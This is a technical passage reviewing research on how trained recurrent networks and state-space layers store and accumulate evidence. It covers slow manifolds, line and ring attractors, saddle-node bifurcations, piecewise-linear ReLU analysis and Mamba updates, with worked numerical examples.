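The slow eigenvector lies along the $\eta$ axis, but the $\eta^2$ term moves states off that axis. States that start on a curve $y = c\,\eta^2$ stay on it if $c$ has the right value. Along the curve, $dy/dt = 2c\eta \times (-0.3\eta) = -0.6c\,\eta^2$, and the second equation requires this to equal $(1 - c)\,\eta^2$, so $c = 1/(1 - 0.6) = 2.5$. States also stay on every curve of the form $y = 2.5\eta^2 + C|\eta|^{10/3}$, but unless $C = 0$ the curve can be differentiated only three times at the fixed point, so $y = 2.5\eta^2$ is the unique smoothest curve.

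If the slow rate were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula for $c$ would divide by zero, because twice the slow rate would equal the fast one. The theory assumes there are no such resonances, in which eigenvalues inside the chosen directions add up to an eigenvalue outside them. It also requires a hyperbolic fixed point, so it does not apply at an exactly neutral point on an ideal line attractor.

The curve reaches beyond the region where the linear equations are accurate, and the motion along it can be nonlinear. Marraffa and colleagues applied this to a 100-unit network trained on the task with two noisy signals and a cue. They held the inputs constant, removed the noise and simulated trajectories. An algorithm called SSMLearn then fitted one polynomial for the shape of the curve and another for the speed along it:

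$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = a_1\eta + a_2\eta^2 + a_3\eta^3 + a_4\eta^4 + a_5\eta^5.$$

Here $\eta$ is the position along the curve, measured from the fixed point the curve is attached to. Linearisation would keep only $a_1$. A fifth-degree polynomial can have up to five zeros, and each zero is a fixed point, so one equation can describe the two answers and the states between them.

With the signals on, the simulated trajectories lay about 0.007 from the fitted curve on average, and the one-dimensional equation reproduced new trajectories with a normalised error of about 0.03. With the signals off, both errors were around 0.05. The reduced equation stays accurate over a whole run, unlike the linearised sentiment network, which failed when it ran on its own output. But this task is easier, because with the signals on, trajectories end at one of two stable points, and small errors along the way disappear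 as the state settles. An accumulator that had to preserve an exact total would be a harder test. The comparison also begins only after the fast transients have died out.

For networks that generate sine waves, the same method gives the amplitude of the wave as well as its frequency, whereas linearisation gave only the frequency. The amplitude can be found because the two-dimensional reduced equations, derived here for a 100-unit network, contain a closed loop that attracts every trajectory. For a target of 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz.

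### A resting point without evidence, a divide with it

With the signals off and one cue on, Marraffa and colleagues found a stable fixed point near the network's starting state, with one mode much slower than the rest. They take the row of slow points, which Mante and colleagues called a line attractor, to be the slow curve attached to this fixed point. Nearby states move quickly onto the curve and then along it towards the fixed point, so slowly that they can appear stationary.

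When a signal comes on, this central point disappears, leaving two stable points, one for each answer, and an unstable point between them. The unstable point separates the states that go to one answer from those that go to the other. The relevant signal moves the unstable point so that the starting state lies on the correct side.

An equation with invented coefficients has the same arrangement:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = -\eta\,(\eta^2 - 0.09)(\eta^2 - 1) + u.$$

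The constant $u$ represents the relevant signal.

| Signal $u$ | Stable points | Unstable points | Where a run from $\eta = 0$ ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | near −1 and 1 | 0.48 | near −1 |
| 0 | −1, 0 and 1 | −0.3 and 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | near −1 and 1 | −0.48 | near 1 |

As $u$ increases from zero, the stable point at 0 and the unstable one at 0.3 approach each other. They merge and vanish when $u$ reaches about 0.01, which removes the only obstacle between the starting state and the answer at 1. This merger is a saddle-node bifurcation, which also creates a ghost. The trained network goes through four such bifurcations as the relevant signal increases from −0.015 to 0.020. The weakest signals used in training, ±0.009, fall inside this range, so the picture of one divide may not describe the hardest trials.

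Marraffa and colleagues also varied the other inputs. With the second signal relevant and fixed at 0.036, they changed the irrelevant signal from −0.036 to 0.036, and the motion along the curve hardly changed. In another test, they gave the two signals opposite signs and gradually shifted the cue from one context to the other by mixing the two cues. The divide crossed the starting state when the cues were equally mixed. So the divide moves with the cue and the relevant signal but not with the irrelevant one, as the task requires.

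The distinction from a line attractor matters because a network with a movable divide can treat evidence differently from an accumulator. Suppose that $u$ is 0.05 for 10 time units and −0.05 from then on. A perfect accumulator, $d\eta/dt = u$, climbs to 0.5, returns to 0 after another 10 units and then turns negative. The equation with five fixed points reaches 0.48 after about 9.5 units, just before the signal reverses. The divide lies at 0.48 under the reversed signal, so the state stays on the positive side however long the opposing evidence lasts. The published analysis holds the signal constant within each run, so it does not show how strong this effect is in the trained network. Reversing the signal halfway through a trial would be a simple test.

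### An input that points the wrong way

In the example that seems most damaging to the linear account, Marraffa and colleagues projected the relevant signal's effect onto the slow curve and compared its direction with the network's choice. At a signal strength of 0.036, the projection pointed towards the wrong answer, but the network still chose the right answer because its starting state was on the correct side of the divide. They conclude that the direction of the input along the curve does not by itself determine the choice.

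That conclusion is right, but the selection-vector account already implies it. In the two-unit example from the introduction, an input effect of $(-0.5, 1)$ initially pushes the state left along the line, but its dot product with the selection vector $(1, 1)$ is 0.5, so the state settles to the right of where it started. SSMLearn projects states perpendicularly onto the curve's tangent direction. If Marraffa and colleagues projected the input in the same way, they measured only the initial push.

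The two accounts are in fact closely related when the signal is weak. Take the linear equations with a constant input, $dx/dt = Ax + Bu$, and multiply both sides by the left eigenvector $\ell$ of the slow mode, with eigenvalue $\mu$:

$$\frac{d(\ell \cdot x)}{dt} = \mu\,(\ell \cdot x) + \ell \cdot Bu.$$

The last term is the dot product of the selection vector with the input's effect. It has the same role as $u$ in the equation with five fixed points, so to first order the selection vector determines which way a signal moves the divide. The nonlinear terms determine how far the divide moves and where the state ends up.

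The 2025 analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt the older account's claim that the network keeps a graded total on a line of fixed points while the signals are on. It gives little reason to doubt the selection vector, which the paper does not compute. One could compare the two directly by calculating $\ell \cdot Bu$ for the signal of 0.036 and checking whether it points towards the correct answer when the perpendicular projection does not.

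Mante led the 2013 study and is also an author of the 2025 paper, so the new reading is unlikely to come from a simple misunderstanding of the older work. But the evidence comes from one trained network, and networks trained from other starting weights could have a different set of fixed points.

### Imperfect attractors stay close to perfect ones

If the line in a trained network is not really a line of fixed points, it may seem wrong to keep calling it a line attractor. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues argue in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that the idea remains useful. One of their examples is small enough to work through:

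$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+.$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. Every point with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and both values positive is a fixed point, so the system has a line attractor of finite length. The eigenvalues are 0 along the line and −2 across it. The memory is the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$.

Now give each unit a small connection of strength $\delta$ to itself. As long as both brackets stay positive, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

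$$\frac{dd}{dt} = \delta\, d.$$

With $\delta = -0.01$, the line collapses to a single stable point in the middle, and every memory eventually fades to zero. With $\delta = 0.01$, the middle point becomes unstable, and two stable points appear at the ends. The two systems behave differently in the long run, but after 10 time units they are still close, with a stored 0.5 at 0.45 in the first and 0.55 in the second. In both, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ still settles about 200 times faster than the difference changes. Ságodi and colleagues calculate that a small random change to the connections gives one stable point with probability three quarters, two stable points with probability one quarter, and an exact line with probability zero.

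In both systems, states approach the surface much faster than they move along it, which is also why Sussillo and Barak's sheet of slow points survived noise in its weights. Mathematicians call this difference in speed normal hyperbolicity, though the general definition also covers surfaces that repel nearby states. The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply to the points on an ideal line attractor, because each has an eigenvalue of 0 along the line and so is not hyperbolic. The line as a whole can still be normally hyperbolic, since that depends on the gap between the eigenvalues along the line and those across it. Neil Fenichel's 1971 theorem guarantees that when the equations change slightly, such a surface stays near its old position, keeps its shape, and still attracts nearby states. It does not guarantee that the surface will contain any fixed points.

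Marraffa and colleagues rely on the same theorem. In their network, the fixed points that anchor the slow curve appear and vanish as the relevant signal changes, so the researchers needed another argument that the curve itself persists. They checked the gap between the eigenvalues at the fixed points and found it large enough over the whole range of signals.

The theorem in its usual form also requires the surface to be bounded, which rules out a line that could hold an arbitrarily large total, though not a ring. Ságodi and colleagues reply that real neural activity has limits, for instance because cells have limited energy. With such limits, an accumulator near the end of its line can't add more evidence in that direction.

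They also prove a result in the reverse direction. If a network has a bounded, attracting, normally hyperbolic surface on which no state moves faster than $v$, then changing the equations by at most $v$ turns it into a perfect continuous attractor. The proof subtracts the motion on the surface and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The top speed on the surface therefore measures how far the network is from a perfect continuous attractor.

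A working memory for a continuous quantity must have such a surface, they argue, if it meets four conditions:

1. Network states and remembered values correspond almost one to one, and the correspondence is smooth.
2. The remembered value drifts at a limited speed.
3. The memory survives noise in the network's state.
4. The memory survives small changes to the equations, such as noise in the weights.

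The first condition gives the surface its shape, and the second keeps the dynamics on it slow. The last two make it attracting and normally hyperbolic. The argument depends most on the fourth condition. A memory that depended on exact tuning would fail it, but so might some useful networks that nobody has tested by changing their weights. In the training experiments, Ságodi and colleagues treat noise in the hidden state and the randomness of gradient descent as jointly sufficient for the third and fourth conditions.

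### Networks that store or integrate an angle

The top speed also limits the memory error. If a state on the surface never moves faster than $v$, then after time $t$ it is at most $vt$ from where it started, so the average error over all stored values is also at most $vt$. For an angle that drifts at up to 0.001 radians per step, the error after 256 steps is at most 0.26 radians, or about 15 degrees. The bound is pessimistic because the average error reaches it only if every state moves at top speed in a constant direction.

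Over long times, how far a stored angle drifts depends more on the fixed points than on the drift speed. On a ring, a state drifts until it reaches the next stable point. If the ring has eight stable points and eight saddles, evenly spaced, no state travels more than a sixteenth of the circle, or 22.5 degrees. If it has no fixed points, the state keeps circulating and the network eventually loses the stored angle completely. A ring with only two fixed points can therefore store an angle very accurately for a minute but be useless for storing it for an hour.

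Ságodi and colleagues tested this on networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, with ten training runs for each combination of size and design. One task was to store an angle through a delay of 50 to 400 steps and then report it. The other was to add up an angular velocity for 256 steps, which is evidence accumulation on a circle. They found the slow surface by running each trained network without input for 16 times the length of the task and keeping the slow parts of its trajectories.

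The networks that learned the tasks well had an attracting ring, and in most of them stable points and saddles alternated around it. A few stored the angle with slow oscillations instead. The number of fixed points varied widely among networks that performed equally well at the trained length. Their errors stayed below the speed bound at that length but diverged later, and the networks with more fixed points had smaller final errors. LSTMs and GRUs gave similar results, and networks that tracked two angles at once developed a doughnut-shaped slow surface.

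These results cover only networks whose normalised squared error was below 1%. The method sometimes failed on the others, so the experiments can't show that every trained network develops such a ring. For networks below that threshold, the results are strong evidence against classifying mechanisms by their number of fixed points, because a network with four fixed points and one with twelve may behave identically for the length of the task.

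The reanalysis by Marraffa and colleagues also includes a ring, in a 256-unit network trained on many tasks, including remembering an angle. They found one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two paths that form a closed loop. Near the stable point, the state moves toward the loop about 100 times faster than it moves along it. They conclude that a continuum of fixed points is the wrong description because small changes would destroy it. Ságodi and colleagues accept the same mathematics but keep the continuum as an idealisation.

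The idealisation of a motionless line seems reasonable for memory without input, as long as the drift is small over the task. It is much less suitable for the decision network while a signal is on, because a signal of 0.15 removes the central fixed point and sends the state to one end.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

A network's design can affect how flat its slow surface becomes. Gu, Su and colleagues, in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (August 2026), trained networks with divisive normalisation, in which the total activity of many cells scales down the response of each one. It is common in the brain's cortex. Leaving out noise and time constants, their equations are

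$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -R + \frac{J f(R) + I}{k + G}, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -G + W f(R).$$

The units $R$ hold the memory and excite one another through the weights $J$. The units $G$ track the activity of $R$ through the weights $W$ and divide the input to $R$. The external signal is $I$, the function $f$ is nonlinear, and the positive constant $k$ prevents division by zero. If the activity of $R$ rises, $G$ also rises and reduces the drive to $R$, which limits runaway growth.

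On the same two kinds of angle task, about 90% of these networks formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. When the networks only had to store an angle, most of the fixed points were "marginal", meaning the largest eigenvalue magnitude was within 0.001 of 1. This is close to neutral but not exactly neutral, since a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999 decays to 67% of its initial size over a 400-step delay. The cubic examples also show that an eigenvalue this close to 1 does not determine how larger displacements evolve.

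When the networks had to integrate a velocity, they often had more saddles than stable points. Gu and colleagues interpret the saddles as slow channels through which the input can move the state smoothly. The excess of saddles is odd because, on an attracting ring where every fixed point is either stable or a saddle, the two kinds must alternate, so there should be equal numbers of each. Some of the missing stable points may be among those the paper classes as marginal.

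To isolate the effect of division, they replaced it with subtraction. The subtractive networks stored angles in much the same way but developed more stable points on the integration task, which the paper calls the ring "shattering". Both designs still did well on both tasks. By the reasoning of Ságodi and colleagues, a ring with many stable points is still a good approximation to a continuous attractor if the drift between them is slow enough.

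The studies disagree more directly about GRUs and LSTMs. Ságodi and colleagues report slow rings in both, while Gu and colleagues report frequent failures and could not train either design to store an angle through the delay. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards separate stable points but acknowledge that task-specific tricks might help. The training procedures differed, and Ságodi and colleagues analysed only networks that had learned well, so the failures may be due as much to training as to limits on what these designs can represent. The failures don't establish Gu and colleagues' stronger claim that division is "mathematically essential" for integrating a changing input, because ordinary networks without it managed the task in the 2024 experiments.

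The same caution applies to the low rank in the title. At 256 units, 35 to 38 patterns accounted for 99% of the squared size of the recurrent weights in the divisive networks, compared with more than 240 in the GRUs and LSTMs. But the divisive networks' weights are all positive and start close to a common value, so a single pattern accounts for most of their size before training. GRU weights start scattered around zero, with no dominant pattern. The subtractive networks also had a much lower rank than the GRUs, which suggests that part of the difference comes from this starting point.

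Over long periods, a flatter ring can be a disadvantage. Along a neutral direction, nothing corrects the random error that noise adds at each step, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. With noise of 0.01 radians per step, it reaches 0.16 radians after 256 steps and 1 radian after 10,000. A stable point pulls the state back after each small disturbance, but it also rounds the stored angle to the nearest stable point. Gu and colleagues found this trade-off in their long simulations, where the divisive networks drifted and the stable points of the subtractive networks limited the error.

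## Replacing the network by many linear pieces

Marraffa and colleagues describe the network's slow motion with one nonlinear equation. The alternative is to use many linear equations and switch between them as the state moves. Sussillo and Barak did this in 2013 by linearising around the slow point nearest the current state. However, the linearised sentiment network drifted away from the real one when it ran on its own output. Later researchers have either trained networks so that linear pieces fit them or built networks out of linear pieces.

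### Training a network together with its linear version

A search for slow points returns a list of points but no rule for matching them to states. Smith and colleagues replaced the search with a second network $E$, a two-layer feedforward network that takes the current state and returns a point to expand around. They call the result a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. It has its own hidden state $a_t$:

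$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*).$$

The Jacobians are those of the recurrent network $F$, evaluated at $e_t$, so only $E$ adds new weights. The output of $E$ can vary continuously, so the system can use a different linear piece at every point of a line attractor.

The equation leaves out the drift at $e_t$, so training has to keep the expansion points slow. It minimises a sum of four terms:

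$$\lambda_1\,(\text{task error of } F) + \lambda_2\,(\text{task error of the linear system}) + \lambda_e \sum_t |e_t - F(e_t, x^*)|^2 + \lambda_a \sum_t |a_t - h_t|^2.$$

The third term makes the expansion points fixed or slow, and the fourth keeps the two hidden states close to each other. For a task with two noisy signals and a cue, Smith and colleagues set the weights on the four terms to 1, 1, 100 and 10. Training adjusts $F$ and $E$ at the same time, so the last two terms affect the recurrent network as well as the expansion points.

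The table gives the error in the hidden state, relative to its length, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Network | Standard linearisation | Co-trained linear system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember three binary values | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Integrate one of two noisy signals | Vanilla, 128 units | 0.385 | 0.009 |

The co-trained system had far smaller errors than standard linearisation, even though it ran on its own output for all 25 steps while standard linearisation started from the true state at every step. But the two columns describe different networks, because Smith and colleagues applied standard linearisation to ordinarily trained networks. Applying standard linearisation to the co-trained networks would show how much of the improvement comes from better expansion points and how much from the network becoming easier to linearise. The trials are also only a seventh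 as long as an average Yelp review.

In the memory task, co-training changed how the network stored information. An ordinary GRU stored the eight combinations of values at stable points with saddles between them. The co-trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and a search with a looser tolerance found more marginal points where the saddles had been. The same thing happened when co-training started from the weights of a trained ordinary GRU. The linear pieces therefore explain a network that works differently from the ordinary GRU the researchers would otherwise have wanted to explain.

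Stable points are easy to give up on this task because each channel receives a new value on two steps out of three on average. The chance of ten silent steps in a row is about 1 in 59,000, and an eigenvalue of 0.975 still preserves 78% of a stored value over ten steps. Stable points might be harder to give up on a task with long silences. For the two noisy signals, the ordinary and co-trained networks had much the same lines and selection vectors, with a leading eigenvalue of 1 in both contexts, so the analysis of those signals probably carries over to ordinary networks.

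The linear pieces also explain how the memory network ignores repeated inputs. A single linear accumulator that received +1 twice would store 2. In the co-trained GRU, the first +1 moves the state to a point where the left eigenvectors of the slow modes are orthogonal to the effect of another +1, so only an input that would flip a stored value moves the state along the slow modes.

Switching creates memory that eigenvalues don't measure. Suppose $E$ returns 1 for positive states and −1 for negative ones, and the recurrent Jacobian is 0.5 at both points. A state of 0.2 moves to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, while a state of −0.2 approaches −1. The state keeps its sign forever, although the time constant at each point is only 1.4 steps.

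Sometimes one linear piece is enough. When Smith and colleagues used their system in a model of 202 neurons recorded from a monkey making reaching movements, the Jacobian had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial.

### Units with a corner instead of a curve

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units follows exactly linear equations, apart from a constant, until some unit changes sign. One unit is enough to see how this works:

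$$z_t = 0.5\,z_{t-1} + w \max(0, z_{t-1}) + h + x_t.$$

The slope is 0.5 for negative states and $0.5 + w$ for positive ones. Without input, each piece has a candidate fixed point at $z = h/(1 - \text{slope})$, which is valid only if it lies within that piece's own region. Finding the fixed points this way requires no optimiser or cutoff for $q$.

| $w$ | $h$ | Solution for negative states | Solution for positive states | What the unit does |
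|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 (stable) | 1 (unstable) | Falls to −1 from below 1, grows from above it |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 (discard) | −1 (discard) | Grows from any state |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | every positive number | Keeps positive totals, forgets negative ones |

The unit in the last row accumulates evidence, but only on one side of zero. If it receives 3 and then −2, it ends at 1. If it receives −2 and then 3, it ends at 2, because half of the −2 leaks away before the 3 arrives. Although both pieces are exactly linear, the effect of the −2 depends on what came before it.

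The exact formula can also fail to identify a good accumulator. Changing $h$ in the last row from 0 to 0.001 removes every fixed point, but a positive total then drifts by only 0.175 over a 175-word review.

With $N$ such units there are up to $2^N$ regions: 1,024 for ten units and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A trained network may visit few of them, but analysing the visited regions one by one is still not enough, as two units without input show:

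$$u_t = -0.5\,u_{t-1} + 2\max(0, v_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = -0.5\,v_{t-1} + 2\max(0, u_{t-1}).$$

When only $u$ is positive, the recurrent Jacobian is the matrix on the left. When only $v$ is positive, it is the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues are −0.5, so every disturbance would eventually die out if the state stayed in either region, but the state changes region at every step.

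| Step | State $(u, v)$ | Positive unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | $u$ |
| 1 | (−0.5, 2.5) | $v$ |
| 2 | (5.25, −1.25) | $u$ |
| 3 | (−2.63, 11.13) | $v$ |
| 4 | (23.56, −5.56) | $u$ |

Both matrices are non-normal and produce temporary growth, and each switch between them happens before decay sets in. The product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of 4.49, the growth factor over two steps. When a state keeps crossing boundaries, the analyst has to multiply the Jacobians along its path, because the separate regions' time constants can be misleading.

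### Tracing the boundary between two answers

In the full space of hidden states, the boundary between two answers is a surface rather than a single point. If one saddle with one unstable direction separates the answers, this surface is the saddle's stable manifold, the set of states that converge to the saddle.

Close to the saddle $p$, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the selection vector $\ell$, the left eigenvector of the unstable mode. This is because a state $z$ reaches $p$ only if it has no component in that mode, which means that $\ell \cdot (z - p) = 0$. The dot product of $\ell$ with the evidence therefore measures both how much evidence enters the mode and how far the evidence moves the state relative to the boundary. In a ReLU network, this is exact until the state leaves the saddle's region.

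Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, follow the boundary into the other regions:

1. Find a saddle with an existing algorithm that solves the linear equations region by region. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue magnitudes below 1 span the boundary in the saddle's region.
2. Sample points on this flat piece and run the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions.
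3. Fit a flat or curved surface to the points in each new region.
4. Repeat from there.

Computing the previous state is harder than computing the next one, because the matrix to invert depends on the previous state's region, which is unknown. The algorithm tries a region, computes the previous state, and checks the result by taking a step forward. This requires every state to have only one predecessor. In the one-unit example with slopes of 0.5 and −1 and no offset, states of −2 and 1 both move to −1, so the previous state can't be determined from −1 alone.

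This cannot happen if the determinants of the Jacobians have the same sign in neighbouring regions. Eisenmann and colleagues enforce this condition with a penalty during training, and checking about 1% of the regions was enough to make their networks almost fully invertible. As with co-training, the analysis requires changing how the network is trained, though in their tests the penalty hardly affected how well the networks reproduced the data.

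Eisenmann and colleagues applied the algorithm to a 15-unit network trained on a two-choice decision task. Only six of the units were ReLUs, so the network had at most 64 regions. It had one stable point for each choice, at distances of 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, and they conclude that the choices have about equal weight.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest push that could reverse a settled decision, but evidence may push in another direction. If it pushes at 60 degrees to the shortest path, and the boundary is flat there, the push has to be twice as large. A bias towards one answer depends on where a trial starts relative to the boundary as well as where it ends.

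The method can't find a boundary if the search missed its saddle. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows as $2^P$, where $P$ is the number of ReLU units. The method also assumes hyperbolic fixed points, so it is better suited to networks that settle on one answer than to networks that store a graded total.

### How few nonlinear units are enough

The six ReLUs in the decision network are typical of an almost-linear network, in which most units are purely linear. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* introduced this design in 2024. A network with $P$ ReLUs has at most $2^P$ regions, however many linear units it has.

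In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) vary $P$ to find out which tasks need nonlinearity. They describe the solution to evidence-accumulation tasks, including IMDB sentiment classification, as simple linear integration. This agrees with the 2019 sentiment study, where a directly trained linear model did almost as well as the LSTM.

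However, the set-up favours that solution, because the network receives pretrained word vectors that already separate words such as "good" and "bad", and the training includes a term that encourages slow modes. Finding slow modes in these networks is therefore weaker evidence than finding them in networks trained only on the task.

A network that needs few ReLUs may still be hard to train with so few. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, start with ten and remove the ones the network doesn't need. They record which regions the trained network visits, then make one ReLU linear at a time, which merges the regions on either side of its boundary. They don't allow a merger that would put two fixed points in the same region. Finally, they retrain the network while gradually making the selected ReLUs linear, with the original network as a guide.

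The rule about mergers follows from the equation for fixed points. In a region with recurrent Jacobian $J$, any fixed point $z$ satisfies $(I - J)z = h$. If $I - J$ is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution, so the region has at most one fixed point. A network with $Q$ isolated fixed points therefore needs at least $Q$ regions and at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLUs.

On memory tasks like the one Sussillo and Barak used, the share of runs that produced a minimal model rose substantially.

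| Task | ReLUs in the final model | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember two binary values | 4 | 48% | 92% |
| Remember three binary values | 6 | 29% | 78% |

The gains on chaotic systems were less even, with an increase from 23% to 82% on the easiest of the four but only from 3% to 8% on one of the hardest. In the memory tasks, the successful small models recovered every stored combination, but only 55% of the expected saddles with two values and 41% with three. They also generally made more errors than the ten-ReLU originals. "Minimal" refers to the number of regions and ReLUs, so a minimal network may not be as good as the original.

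The proof excludes continuous sets of fixed points, including line attractors, and this is the main restriction for evidence accumulation. The one-unit accumulator, for example, has infinitely many fixed points in a single region, where $1 - \text{slope}$ is zero.

Training would more likely produce a slope such as 0.999, which satisfies the assumption but makes the result fragile. The fixed point for an offset $h$ is then at $h/0.001$. An offset of 0.001 puts it at 1, and an offset of −0.001 puts it at −1, which is outside the region, so the region no longer counts as having a fixed point. This change in offset shifts the final total by at most 0.35 over 175 steps, less than the effect of a single word of strength 1. The reduction could therefore protect or merge an accumulator's regions because of offsets that hardly affect the accumulator's answers.

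### Layers whose memory is linear from the start

Some language models avoid regions by making the memory update linear in the hidden state. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) found that removing the nonlinearity from the recurrent step improved accuracy on most tasks in a benchmark of long sequences. The nonlinearity moves to feedforward blocks between the recurrent layers. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* proves that nonlinear recurrent networks are still more expressive than linear ones.

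Mamba, the best-known design with a selective state-space layer, also lets each token control the update. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) writes it as

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t.$$

The layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its current input, while $A$ is fixed after training. For a coordinate with $A = -1$, the time constant is $1/\Delta_t$ steps. The stored value barely changes when $\Delta_t = 0.001$, but the layer erases more than 99% of it when $\Delta_t = 5$.

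The effect of an earlier input $x_s$ on the output at step $T$ is

$$C_T^\top\, \bar{A}_T \bar{A}_{T-1} \cdots \bar{A}_{s+1}\, \bar{B}_s x_s,$$

which *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses to express the layer as a table of weights between positions. Given the layer's inputs, this formula is exact, so no approximation errors accumulate. The matrices $\bar{A}_t$ are diagonal, so the left and right eigenvectors are simply the coordinate axes. Within one layer, no activity moves from one coordinate to another, as it did in the two-unit example from the introduction.

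It would be a mistake to conclude that the words' contributions simply add. The proof that a linear system can't negate assumed that the words don't change the matrices, and here they do. Three coordinates with the fixed readout $y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ are enough to negate a short phrase:

| Word | $h_1$ (total) | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | unchanged | add 8 | add 8 |
| good | add 1 | multiply by 0.25 | multiply by 0.5 |
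| bad | subtract 1 | multiply by 0.75 | multiply by 0.5 |

Starting from zero, "good" gives +1 and "bad" gives −1. "Not good" gives $1 + 2 - 4 = -1$, and "not bad" gives $-1 + 6 - 4 = +1$. Every update is linear in the state. The nonlinearity is in the way the word sets the multiplier, which produces the same kind of product of state and word that the sentiment GRU used. (This version works only for an isolated phrase, because a later "good" changes $h_2$ and $h_3$ again. A trained Mamba model could also handle "not good" in the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the state update, or in a lower layer.)

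Linearisation is more informative when several layers are stacked. Lower layers feed upper ones but not the reverse, so the recurrent Jacobian of the whole stack is block triangular. Its eigenvalues are the decay factors of the separate layers, plus zeros from the convolutions, but the selection vectors are no longer the coordinate axes.

Suppose the first unit in the introduction's two-unit example belongs to an upper layer and the second to a lower one. The selection vector is $(1, 1)$, so evidence still held in the lower layer already counts towards the upper layer's total. The connection between the units passes through nonlinear blocks, which an analyst has to differentiate at the states that a particular text produces.

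As of October 2026, there seems to be no study dedicated to evidence accumulation in selective layers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that research on the internal mechanisms of language models still concentrates on transformers. The closest work is perhaps *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), which studies how Mamba-2 learns a Markov chain's transition probabilities from the sequence it is reading. Estimating those probabilities requires counts of past transitions, and a layer can hold such counts only if its decay factors stay close to 1. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measures how strongly tokens influence the state and how strongly the state influences the output, but these influences can be strong without lasting.

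Studies of what the states contain have had mixed results. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tried to classify text from the raw recurrent states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, but did no better than always choosing the most common class. The states of different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, which corresponds to an angle of less than one degree. A large component common to all texts could hide small differences that carry the evidence, so this result doesn't rule out a running total. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) found that the recurrent states of such models contain concepts the models can put into words, although whether editing a state changed the output depended on the task and the kind of edit.

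The sentiment experiment would be easy to repeat on a selective layer. An analyst could find the coordinates whose decay factors, multiplied over a whole review, stay close to 1, and check whether positive and negative words shift those coordinates in opposite directions.

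## Networks that solve the task without a line attractor

Most of the trained accumulators described so far have a row of slow points and at least one mode that barely decays. The task may require this arrangement, in which case a brain or an unfamiliar network that solves the same task probably has it too. But the networks may instead share it because of how researchers train them, and other solutions may exist that ordinary training rarely reaches.

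### Thousands of networks on three tasks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four designs (vanilla, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes, four strengths of L2 regularisation and 30 random seeds. The networks had to remember three binary values, generate a sine wave at a given frequency, or integrate whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected.

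One comparison of the geometry of the networks' activity reduced each network's activity to its main principal components, then found the linear transformation that best matched one network's activity to another's. On this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. But this similarity may not reflect what the networks have learned. In one example, a trained tanh network was more similar to an untrained tanh network than to a trained ReLU network.

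The other comparison used only the connections between fixed points, not distances or shapes. For the binary memories, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network slightly away from a fixed point, 100 times per point, and recorded which fixed point it moved to. They used the frequencies to build a table of links between fixed points for each network, then judged how similar networks were by comparing their tables. The tables varied much less between designs than the geometry did.

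Comparing two tables requires matching the fixed points one to one, so both networks need the same number of them. The study discarded the networks whose number differed from the most common one, fewer than 10% of the population. Three independent binary memories, each with two stable points and an unstable one between them, would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. If 27 was the most common number, the study would have excluded a network like Sussillo and Barak's, where the search found 26. Some of the reported agreement therefore comes from the selection, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the need for equal numbers the method's one major limitation.

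For the cue task, they linked each slow point to its nearest neighbours. This tests whether the slow points lie along a curve, since points on any curve form a chain, but it doesn't test how the network uses them. The resulting graphs clustered by activation function but not strongly by network design.

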